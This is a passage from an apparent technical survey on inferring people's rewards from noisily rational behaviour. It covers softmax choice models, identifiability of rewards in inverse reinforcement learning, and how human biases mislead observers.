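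exp(r₁ + V(s₂) − V(s₁)) · exp(r₂ + V(s₃) − V(s₂)) · … = exp(total reward − V(s₁))

When the probabilities of the turns along a route are multiplied, the soft values of the intermediate states cancel, and the value at the destination is zero. A driver who decides turn by turn with soft values therefore chooses whole routes with the same probabilities as the route softmax, so the taxi results support both models equally.

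The two models differ when the dynamics are random. For that case, Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and multiplied exp(total reward) by the transition probabilities. This gives the same optimistic preference for gambles as exact inference with the optimality variable. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to random dynamics, and maximum causal entropy followed in 2010.

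The action softmax differs from the other two even without randomness. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B. The route softmax gives each path a probability of one third, but the action softmax gives path 3 one half and paths 1 and 2 one quarter each, because the driver first chooses between path 3 and a road that later splits into the other two. On the way back from B, the forks come in a different order and the probabilities change.

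The action softmax can even make the worst path the most probable. Suppose paths 1 and 2 start on the same road and are each worth 0.3 more than path 3. The driver takes the shared road with probability 57% and is then equally likely to take either path, so paths 1 and 2 get 29% each. Path 3 gets 43%. This may be why, in the taxi study, the best route under the weights learned by the action softmax matched the drivers' routes slightly better than the model's most probable route did.

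The action softmax became common through Bayesian IRL, in which the observer computes a probability for every candidate reward function instead of picking one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that an expert tries to maximise her total reward and that her policy does not change over time. The higher an action's optimal value, the more likely she should be to choose it. They model this likelihood with an exponential because it satisfies their assumptions and is easy to work with. Their parameter, which corresponds to β here, represents the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

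They tested the method on simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One expert had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the best policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than an earlier IRL algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell did, even though neither expert chose by a softmax over optimal values. An inexact model of the expert can therefore be useful, at least compared with one that assumes no mistakes.

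In their formula for the posterior, however, Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator of the softmax as a constant, although it changes with the reward function. Taken literally, the formula makes a reward function more probable if one adds the same amount to the reward of every state, even though this would change none of the expert's choices.

### People as inverse planners

Psychologists have used a softmax over actions to explain how people guess one another's goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that people assume someone they are watching acts roughly rationally, and infer that person's goal with Bayes' rule. In the model, each step has a cost until the agent reaches its goal. The agent chooses among possible steps with probabilities given by a softmax over their expected values, which are the negatives of their expected costs.

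Participants watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. In the first experiment, 16 participants saw 99 animations on a grid with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall in the way, sometimes with a gap. Each animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was to be the dot's.

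Participants' ratings depended on what the dot could have done instead. If it went round a wall that had a gap, they thought B was unlikely, because the gap offered a shorter way to B. If the wall had no gap, they rated A and B about equally likely after the same path.

In the second experiment, another 16 participants saw the longest version of each path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched up to four complete trips and then judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. On some of the trips, the alien made a detour through the same spot, as if it had an errand there.

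Baker and colleagues compared four models. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal; in the second, the goal can change on the way; and in the third, the agent may also have a subgoal. The fourth is a simple heuristic based only on the agent's latest move. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with participants' judgements.

| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move |
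|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Future route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The correlations for the best models are very high, but in the first experiment the heuristic did almost as well as the changing-goal model. The two made similar predictions for most of the animations. They differed when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. When the dot had gone round a wall with a gap and was now moving in a direction consistent with both A and B, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equal.

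The changing-goal model fitted best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants picked the kind of goal that best explained the animations as a whole, and they show that an ideal Bayesian observer would have picked the same kind as the participants in each experiment.

The fitted β also depended on which goals the model allowed. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2. Under a fixed goal, a detour can only be noise, so the best fit has a lower β, which means a noisier agent. Similarly, an observer who does not consider that a driver may have stopped to post a letter will conclude that she navigates badly.

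These experiments support the idea that people infer goals by assuming approximate rationality. They don't show that people choose their own actions by a softmax, because the experimenters drew the dot's paths and compared the models with participants' guesses. All four models also used the same softmax for the agent's moves, so the comparison tested ideas about goals, not the softmax. Baker and colleagues say that future research should test the assumption that observers expect this kind of random choice. They add that people may be unusually good at both performing and interpreting navigation.

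### Two doors

A small example shows how much the choice between these models matters. A person stands in front of two doors, and opening either carries no penalty. The first leads to a room with one action, worth 1, and the second to a room with ten actions, each also worth 1. Once inside, she can take only one action.

Both doors have an optimal value of 1, so under the action softmax she chooses each half the time. Under the soft-optimal policy, the first room has a soft value of log(e) = 1 and the second has log(10e) = 3.3. The difference is log 10, or 2.3, so she chooses the second door with odds of 10 to 1. The route softmax gives the same odds, because ten of the eleven possible routes go through the second door.

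Now suppose she chooses each door half the time because she does not care which one she takes. An observer knows what the actions in the rooms are worth and assumes that she follows the soft-optimal policy, which would choose the second door 10 times as often as the first. To explain her even split, he has to give the second door a reward of −2.3, so he wrongly concludes that she dislikes it.

A designed agent's preference for the second door can be deliberate, since it keeps options open, as with the robot that learned to run in every direction. An observer who attributes this preference to a person who lacks it has to invent a dislike to cancel it. If somebody then replaced the ten actions with a single action worth 3, an assistant working from the inferred reward would still send her through the first door. It would value the second door at 3 − 2.3 = 0.7, although choosing that door would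 leave her better off by 2.

A higher β does not remove the error. The gap between the soft values shrinks to 2.3/β, but the softmax multiplies the gap by β, so the predicted odds remain 10 to 1. The inferred dislike does shrink in units of reward, to 0.77 at β = 3.

The models also differ on the gamble from the previous section, which was a choice between a safe option worth −1 and a fair coin toss for 0 or −10.

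| Model | Odds for the ten-action room | Probability of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Route softmax (2008 version) | 10 to 1 | 58% |
| Action softmax | 1 to 1 | 1.8% |
| Soft-optimal policy | 10 to 1 | 1.8% |

The odds of 10 to 1 also depend on how one counts actions. Levine starts from a uniform prior over actions and drops it from the equations as a constant, which is correct if every state has the same number of actions, but here the numbers differ. If the prior is uniform over the actions that each room offers, every action in the second room has a prior of one tenth, and the average backward message is the same in both rooms. Conditioning on optimality then predicts 50/50. It predicts 10 to 1 if the prior covers the same ten actions in both rooms and nine of them are impossible in the first. Maximising reward plus entropy always gives 10 to 1. A designer can choose any of these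 conventions, but an observer who chooses the wrong one will misinterpret the person's choices.

There are also people for whom 10 to 1 would be right. The first room might be a café with one dish and the second a food hall with ten, all equally good on average. If a person's appetite varies from day to day and she expects to know what she wants once she sees the food, the food hall is worth more to her. With independent Gumbel shocks for each dish, the best of ten is worth log 10 more on average than a single dish, which equals the entropy bonus. The bonus is then part of her welfare, but it would not be if the ten actions were ten identical doughnuts.

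*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers choose optimally but that an observer sees only part of their rewards, as McFadden assumed of households. It shows that maximum entropy IRL is a special case of this approach, which it applies to trajectories from a large Brazilian city. On this account, an observer should count two routes separately if the driver could have her own reasons for preferring either, not just because both appear on the map.

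City streets can produce large differences of this kind. A driver crossing a grid of five blocks by five has 252 equally short routes. If she values a single motorway route round the grid as much as each of these, and we ignore turns, the route softmax predicts odds of 252 to 1 for the grid. An observer who uses this model and sees her take the grid half the time and the motorway half the time will infer that she dislikes the grid by 5.5 units. Ziebart and colleagues reduced this problem by considering only reasonably good routes. Their fitted model still included a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which they say helps to discourage routes made up of many short roads. Drivers may dislike such routes, but a model that overcounts routes through dense streets would need a similar penalty even if they didn't. The published results cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

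### Letting similar routes share probability

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, try to correct the counting directly. They argue that the softmax came from models of choice between distinct options, whereas the possible movements of a person or a robot arm form a continuum in which many are nearly the same. Their model, LESS, divides the exponential of a trajectory's reward by its total similarity to all available trajectories:

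P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory and s measures how similar two trajectories are in their features. The similarity is greatest when the features are identical and falls along a bell curve as they differ more. The sum includes the trajectory itself, so ten identical trajectories each get a tenth of the weight that one would have alone, and a trajectory unlike all the others keeps its full weight. McFadden's more general models also let similar options share probability, but LESS calculates the similarity from the features.

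If the ten actions behind the second door are identical, each has a weight of e/10, and together they have the same weight as the one action behind the first door. LESS then predicts 50/50, so the false dislike disappears. If the ten are completely different, as the dishes in the food hall might be, LESS again predicts odds of 10 to 1 for the second door.

Bobu and colleagues tested the model on 80 people recruited online and excluded three for inattention. One group of 40 chose between two equally short paths, one on each side of an obstacle (a third, longer path served as an attention check), and 47.5% chose the left one. The other group, of 37, had two extra paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path and just as short. The route softmax predicts that the share choosing left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts that it will stay at 47.5%. In this group, 15 people (41%)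 chose left.

This differs significantly from the route softmax's prediction that about nine people would go left, but not from LESS's prediction. With only 37 people, the true share could plausibly lie between about 26% and 57%. The test also treats the 47.5% as exact, although it is an estimate from 40 people. The study is therefore moderate evidence against the route softmax and rather weak evidence for the precise form of LESS. Participants in the second group also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

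In the example of three paths from A to B, Ziebart and colleagues present the action softmax's split of 50%, 25% and 25% as a defect. But the study by Bobu and colleagues suggests that drivers might split in roughly that way if paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a block they pass. The action softmax would then be right only by luck, because its probabilities depend on where the paths fork and not on how similar they are.

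To test reward inference, Bobu and colleagues first simulated people who chose by either LESS or the route softmax. With 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each, the observer gave more probability to the true reward when assuming the model that had produced the choices. This is expected, and it doesn't establish which model describes people. But the simulations do show that an observer using the route softmax learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible trajectories, because the similar alternatives all lower the demonstration's probability, and too much from one that resembles few.

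They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from the person's own body. The observer could not consider every movement the arm could make, so each demonstration was compared with a random sample of 10 to 1,000 alternatives. The researchers repeated this with ten samples of each size and measured how much the inferred rewards varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results with samples of up to 100 alternatives, and the two models did about equally well with 300 or more.

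When the researchers combined the demonstrations of all 12 people, LESS was the less consistent model at the smallest sample size. Their explanation is that a few of the 12 demonstrations will probably have no close neighbours. These dominate the inference under the route softmax, so it keeps returning the same answer, which may be wrong if the unusual demonstrations are misleading. The experiment could measure consistency but not accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

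LESS also needs the right features to judge similarity. Bobu and colleagues repeated part of the simulation with an observer who lacked two features that affected similarity but not reward, and LESS still did better than the route softmax when the simulated people chose by LESS. They acknowledge that the result could reverse if a feature unknown to the observer made every option different to the person. For example, an observer who can't taste the food might treat ten different dishes as ten copies of one. If the person then visits the food hall ten times as often as the café because it offers more dishes, the observer will wrongly infer that she likes the food hall's door.

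## Which rewards fit a policy that is known exactly

So far, every observer has lacked something, such as a feature, the right β or the right version of the softmax. Suppose now that an observer has all of these, knows the dynamics and the probability of every action in every state, and is watching a person who really is soft-optimal. He still cannot tell which reward she has, because many different rewards lead to the same policy.

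### Fitting values instead of rewards

The observer of the taxi drivers had to solve a planning problem for every set of weights he tried. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, avoid this by estimating the value of each state first and computing the reward afterwards. They use Todorov's class of problems, in which the agent directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. If it does nothing, the state drifts according to known *passive dynamics* p(s′|s). The agent can replace these with other probabilities π(s′|s), but it pays a price equal to the KL divergence between the two. Each state also has a reward r(s). The best choice is

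π(s′|s) = p(s′|s) · exp(V(s′)) / Σ p(s″|s) · exp(V(s″))

For example, suppose a walker at a fork would drift left or right with equal probability, but she goes left 80% of the time. Then exp(V) is four times as large on the left, so the left path is worth log 4, or 1.39, more to her. If the ground sloped so that she would drift left 80% of the time anyway, the same behaviour would show no preference.

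Dvijotham and Todorov choose the values that make the recorded moves most probable. This search cannot get stuck at a false optimum, and each step needs only the passive dynamics and counts of how often the agent entered and left each state. For a task that ends at a goal, the reward then follows from one formula:

r(s) = V(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) · exp(V(s′))

They tested the method on simulated grids with obstacles, where the agent was an ordinary planner whose moves succeeded 90% of the time. The model was therefore slightly wrong, but the values it recovered were very similar to the true ones. The resulting policy was 6% worse than the best one on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% worse on a grid of size 40. Searching for the reward directly gave the same result but took about 20 times as long. They also showed that the 2008 version of maximum entropy IRL does this slower search when the passive dynamics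 are uniform.

Dvijotham and Todorov describe their method as the first inverse method that does not solve the forward problem, but economists already had a similar shortcut. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace it to Hotz and Miller, who showed in 1993 that the differences in value between actions can be calculated from choice probabilities. Economists could then estimate people's utilities without repeatedly solving the planning problem.

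Dvijotham and Todorov also say that the policy determines the reward uniquely in their problems. This is because they assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the penalty for each action is fixed in advance. If the walker could also enjoy turning left for its own sake, the observer could not tell whether she liked the turn or the place it led to.

### The full set of compatible rewards

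Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits when actions can carry rewards too. In their setting, the agent discounts the future: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. With temperature α, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

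where the average E is over next states. Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

The observer knows π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that he can put any function f of the state in its place:

**r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ E[f(s′)]**

To check this, take any f, define r by the formula, and guess that the soft value of each state is f(s). Then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[f(s′)] = α log π(a|s) + f(s). The soft maximum over actions is

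α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = f(s) + α log Σ π(a|s) = f(s)

because the probabilities add up to one. So the guess satisfies the soft Bellman equations. No other solution exists, because at the state where another solution exceeded f by the most, the equations would limit the excess to γ times itself, so it could not be positive. The same reasoning rules out a shortfall. The soft-optimal policy for r is therefore exp((Q − f)/α), which is π.

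Counting gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 50 numbers. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state add up to one. The 10 missing numbers are the values f(s).

When f = 0, α log π is itself a valid reward. If the commuter cycles on 73% of mornings and α = 1, the observer can give cycling a reward of −0.31 and the bus −1.31. The entropy bonus then cancels the expected reward, and every state has a soft value of zero, so she has no reason to look ahead.

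Every policy that gives all actions positive probability is therefore soft-optimal for some reward, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the chooser has a goal. A loaded die that lands on six half the time, and on each other face a tenth of the time, is soft-optimal for a reward that is 1.61 higher for six than for any other face. The formula also applies to a language model's probabilities for the next word.

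It can become evidence if the observer rules out some rewards beforehand. Suppose he requires the reward to depend on the state alone. With 10 states and 5 actions, 10 numbers then have to account for 40 independent probabilities, and most policies will not fit. Cao and colleagues show that a policy has a state-only reward exactly when some function V satisfies

α log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = γ (E[V(s′)|a] − E[V(s′)|b])

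for every state and every pair of actions. In other words, all of her preferences between actions must come from where the actions lead.

### Two rewards that disagree after a change

Suppose a person in state s can take action a, which leads to place A, or action b, which leads to place B. The task ends there. She picks a with probability 0.8. Let α = 1 and γ = 1, which causes no difficulty in a task this short. The log-odds are log 4, or 1.39. Here are three of the rewards that fit:

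| | Action a | Action b | Place A | Place B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the action | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward on the place | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |

Now somebody swaps the destinations, so that a leads to B and b leads to A. She will still pick a with probability 0.8 if she liked the action, but with probability 0.2 if she liked the place. An assistant that has learned the wrong reward will take her to the wrong place four times out of five, although it predicted her behaviour perfectly before the swap.

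Other rewards that fit the policy lead to different predictions. Let g be how much more a is worth than b in itself, and d how much more A is worth than B. The observed policy fixes only the sum, g + d = 1.39. After the swap, the log-odds are g − d, which can be any number. For instance, a may be worth 8.61 less to her than b, and A worth 10 more than B, in which case she will almost never choose a after the swap.

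This is why Cao and colleagues distinguish imitating a person from learning her reward. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people respond differently when government policy changes, so patterns in their past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. To predict what a person will do in new circumstances, an observer needs her actual reward, not just one that reproduces her old choices.

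The observer's prediction also depends on how he records the reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding γf(s′) − f(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ does not change the optimal policy in any environment. In the example, the observer could record a reward of 1.39 for moving to A, whichever action leads there. After the swap, action b would earn that reward, and he would predict a with probability 0.2, just as if the reward were attached to the place itself. His prediction is wrong only if he assigns the 1.39 to action a because a used to lead to A.

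### What a second environment adds

Watching the person after the swap would show how much of her preference is for the action and how much is for the place. If she picks each action half the time, then g − d = 0, and both g and d are 0.69, so she likes the action and the place equally. The observer can then test the whole model by letting both actions lead to A. The places no longer differ, so she should choose a with log-odds of 0.69, or 67% of the time. If she chooses it at a different rate, at least one of his assumptions is false.

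A second discount factor works similarly. Suppose another person has the same reward but counts the next step half as much. Her log-odds of picking a are g + 0.5d, so she picks a 80% of the time if the reward is on the action and 67% if it is on the place.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Subtracting one agent's reward formula from the other's removes the unknown reward and leaves linear equations whose unknowns are the two agents' soft values. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 equations for 20 unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, either no reward fits both agents or the reward is determined up to a constant.

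"Enough" has an exact meaning. Suppose that functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. The environments differ enough if this is possible only when w or w̃ is constant. Otherwise, the observer could add a non-constant amount to the reward without changing either agent's policy.

They illustrated the result with randomly generated rewards and dynamics for 10 states and 5 actions. When they used the exact policy for γ = 0.95, the fitted reward reproduced that policy almost perfectly but clearly differed from the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before.

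Real data would make this harder, because an observer has to estimate both policies. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the policies can become large errors in the reward if the environments are too similar. In the example with actions a and b, discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90 give log-odds that differ by only 0.05d. An error of 0.02 in that difference shifts the estimate of d by 0.4, compared with about 0.03 when the discount factors are 0.95 and 0.25.

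The observer also has to know the discount factors. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions. Changing a single person's environment avoids the need for two discount factors, but it works only if she notices the change. If nobody tells her about it, she will keep choosing action a 80% of the time, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she likes the action.

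A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. At the last step, only the immediate reward and the known value of the final state matter, so her choices there reveal how the actions differ in immediate reward. Her earlier choices then reveal how much she values the states ahead. Cao and colleagues prove that her choices determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, she could be in any of the states just before the deadline, and her possible plans divide her time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. Seven steps are enough in one of their examples, which has three states in a loop. The observer needs records of many episodes, since each episode shows only one choice at each distance from the deadline.

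If the reward depends only on the state, a single environment may be enough to determine it. The observer can compare two states whenever the person could have moved to either from the same place. If the dynamics are deterministic, the observer can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of these comparisons connect all the states.

The chains can break even in ordinary routines. Suppose a person visits one of several cafés every morning and one of several bars every evening. The observer learns which café and which bar she prefers, but he never sees her choose between a café and a bar. If he adds 1 to the reward of every café and subtracts 1/γ from that of every bar, the gain at each café cancels the discounted loss at the bar that follows, and her policy stays the same. Dvijotham and Todorov's uniqueness claim needs the same qualification, because their method would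 fit rewards shifted in this way equally well.

All these results assume that the observer knows the form of the randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to agents that maximise reward plus a smooth bonus for randomness other than entropy. The condition for identifying the reward stays the same, but the inferred reward changes. The extension does not cover an agent that takes the best action except for occasional random slips. If the person above slips on 40% of her choices and then picks either action with equal probability, she chooses a 80% of the time whenever it is better, however small the difference. The observer therefore learns only that a is better, because the figure of 1.39 depends on the softmax assumption.

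### Estimating a reward from limited data

A real observer has to estimate the policy from a finite record. Recent statistical work shows how accurate the observer can be, but it has to deal with the unknown f in some way.

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose one of the rewards that fit the expert's policy. They first estimate the policy from a long record of behaviour, in which each state depends on the one before. They then pick a reward by least squares, weighting states and actions by how often the expert visits them. They prove bounds on the error for a given amount of data, and a limit on how accurately any method can recover a reward when f is fixed. They note that choosing one reward this way does not remove the ambiguity. With more data, the estimate gets closer to the chosen reward, which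 may not be the expert's own.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that some questions have the same answer for every compatible reward. Take any policy and add up the discounted contributions of f along a trajectory:

[f(s₀) − γ f(s₁)] + γ [f(s₁) − γ f(s₂)] + γ² [f(s₂) − γ f(s₃)] + … = f(s₀)

Every term after the first cancels, and f(s₀) does not depend on the policy. The difference in value between two policies is therefore the same for all compatible rewards, and the observer can compute it with log π as the reward. In the example with actions a and b, always choosing a is worth 1.39 more than always choosing b, whether she likes the action or the place. An adviser who doesn't know why she prefers a could still tell her what she would lose by switching to b. This holds only while the dynamics stay the same. After the swap, she would lose 1.39 by switching to b if she likes the action, and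 gain 1.39 if she likes the place.

Van der Laan and colleagues also give confidence intervals for such quantities, using flexible machine-learning estimates of the policy and the dynamics. They assume that the softmax model is correct and that no action's probability is too close to zero. Researchers who want a single reward can add a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one reference action in each state to zero. This makes sense if the action is something like buying nothing. But in the example, the only action in each place is to finish. If that action and b both get zero, the places are worth nothing and action a gets the whole 1.39. The researcher has then assumed that she likes the action, and he will predict 0.8 after the swap.

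In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, like those in the taxi study. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trajectories, so four times as much data halves the error. Their error measure places little emphasis on differences that are hard to detect from the data. The guarantee holds even if no weighting of the features explains the expert's behaviour exactly. In that case, the estimate approaches the weights that fit best, which need not describe what the expert wants.

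They also show that fitting a policy directly to the data is equivalent to IRL with rewards of the form α log π, which is the case f = 0. An observer who only copies a person's choice probabilities could therefore claim to have inferred her reward.

### The scale and the sign of the reward

When actions have later consequences, the observer can still recover only the product of β and the reward, as with the commuter's single choice. If the reward and the temperature both triple, every soft value triples too, and the policy stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in units of the temperature. Other researchers choose the β that best predicts behaviour, but they must first fix the scale of the reward in some other way.

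Observing the person in more situations does not reveal the scale. If the commuter is more erratic when she is tired, the observer may be able to tell that her β has halved, assuming her reward has not changed, but not whether it fell from 2 to 1 or from 6 to 3.

The sign of the reward can't be determined from the policy either, because (−β) · (−r) = β · r. Suppose the commuter cycles on 73% of mornings. She may value cycling 1 more than the bus and have β = 1, or value it 1 less and have β = −1, so that she tends to pick whatever is worse for her. When choices have later consequences, a negative β turns the soft maximum in the Bellman equations into a soft minimum, and reversing the reward still gives the same policy. The two accounts therefore predict the same behavior in every environment.

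If an assistant assumes that β is positive, it will infer that the commuter wants to cycle and pump up her tyres, but if it assumes that β is negative, it will infer that she wants to avoid cycling and hide her bicycle. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive. This is surely right for most people most of the time, but it is an assumption that nothing in the commuter's behaviour could confirm.

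### When the planner is unknown too

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this problem. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer the planner as well as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann place no limits on the planner and assume that the observer knows the policy π perfectly. They call a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward compatible if p(R) = π.

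Every reward then belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return π. Suppose an assistant tries to maximise the person's reward without knowing which one it is. Its loss for a given reward is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for that reward. Whatever the assistant does, its loss for at least one possible reward would be at least half of the largest possible loss for any policy and any reward.

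A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three compatible pairs that nobody would accept as an account of a person:

- a planner that ignores the reward and returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
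- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

The greedy pair resembles the reward α log π, since both just restate the policy as a reward.

Each of the three pairs above can be built from the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. One added instruction applies the planner to the reward, which gives π, and another short instruction turns π into any of the three. The program for each is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest one, so a preference for simplicity cannot rule these pairs out.

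The same reasoning applies to the sign. If (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that reverses the reward before applying p, which takes one extra instruction. Suppose the commuter almost always attends her meetings but one day oversleeps and misses one. The ordinary explanation is that she wanted to attend and made a mistake. Her whole record fits equally well with the reversed explanation, that she always wants to miss her meetings, usually fails, and succeeded this time.

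The argument depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the correct explanation of a person has a very short code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short, though they acknowledge that the term has no settled definition. One could also object that even a few extra instructions matter: if each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, three bits make it eight times less likely. But a program that minimizes reward doesn't have to be longer than one that maximizes it, so this is a weak reason to believe that people pursue what they want rather than the opposite.

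Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the three pairs above, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. These examples make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The problem of the reversed sign remains even if the conjecture is false.

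### Replies to the argument

Asking the person what she wants gives the observer no new information, because her answer is another action that the policy already includes. To use it as evidence of her reward, he has to assume that people usually tell the truth about their wishes, because a reversed planner would make her say the opposite of what she wants.

The three pairs can predict new behaviour. A greedy pair built from any model that predicts her future choices well will predict them equally well, although one built from a list of her past choices will only restate that list.

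Another reply is that apparent mistakes are rational because people make the best use of limited computation, perhaps for the environment in which their ancestors lived. Assuming this would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the approach seems extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

A more practical response is to accept that the observer needs some assumption about the planner and to look for a weak one. Under the strong assumption that the person is soft-optimal with positive β, the identifiability theorems show that only f and the scale remain unknown, and that a suitable second environment determines f up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption because it leaves out systematic bias. They see promise in an early method that starts with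 a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit a biased person's behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examines whether an observer can learn biases from data in this way. Starting near rationality is itself an assumption, and it keeps the method away from the reversed explanation.

The assumption may not have to be exact. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that an observer who knew only the type of a person's bias inferred her reward significantly better than one who assumed she was noisily rational.

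People also infer one another's wishes, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. People's agreement suggests that a machine could use the same assumptions if somebody managed to write them down. But observers who share a wrong assumption will also agree, so their agreement does not show that they have understood the commuter.

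## Biased people read as noisily rational

Real people are not soft-optimal. They plan too few steps ahead, overestimate their luck, overlook options and stick to old habits. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality may conclude that a person wants the results of her mistakes. The harm depends largely on whether her mistakes are independent of one another or systematic.

### Independent and systematic errors

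Under the softmax rule, each choice is an independent random draw. If a person takes the worse of two options on Monday, she is no more likely to take it on Tuesday. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of somebody who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. An observer who knows she wants a short walk and assumes Boltzmann rationality will still confidently predict route B for the fifth day.

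Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead. In their model, a person picks a whole policy π with probability proportional to exp(β · J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, and then sticks to it. Her past actions show which policy she picked, so they help predict her next action.

The two models also lead to different conclusions about an unknown reward. Suppose an observer thinks the walker is equally likely to value route A 1 unit more or 1 unit less than route B. If he treats her choices as independent and assumes β = 1, he gives the first hypothesis a probability of 98% after four mornings on route A, and after ten he is practically certain. If he instead assumes that she once settled on a habit, either always A or always B, and was e times as likely to settle on the better route, the first morning on route A raises the probability to 73%. It stays there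 however long he watches, because the later mornings repeat the same decision.

### Simulated biases

Measuring how often an observer misreads real people is hard because nobody knows their true rewards. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan therefore simulated biased people in *Human irrationality*, so they could compare the inferred reward with the true one. They produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, the recursion that gives the value of each state.

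| Bias | What changes in the person's planning |
|---|---|
| Noise | A softmax-weighted average of the actions' values replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Chance plays a smaller (or larger) part than it really does |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more (or less) probable than they are |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses shrink to their logarithms, and losses can weigh more than gains |
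| Extremal bias | The best moment counts, not the sum of all moments |
| Short-sightedness | Later rewards count for too little, or for nothing beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over the near future and slowly after that |

The first set of environments contained 20 random ones, each with ten states and two actions. The observer considered 64 possible reward functions and watched for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The second was a 5-by-5 grid with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect, where one in five moves slipped sideways. In the third, a simulated car merged into traffic.

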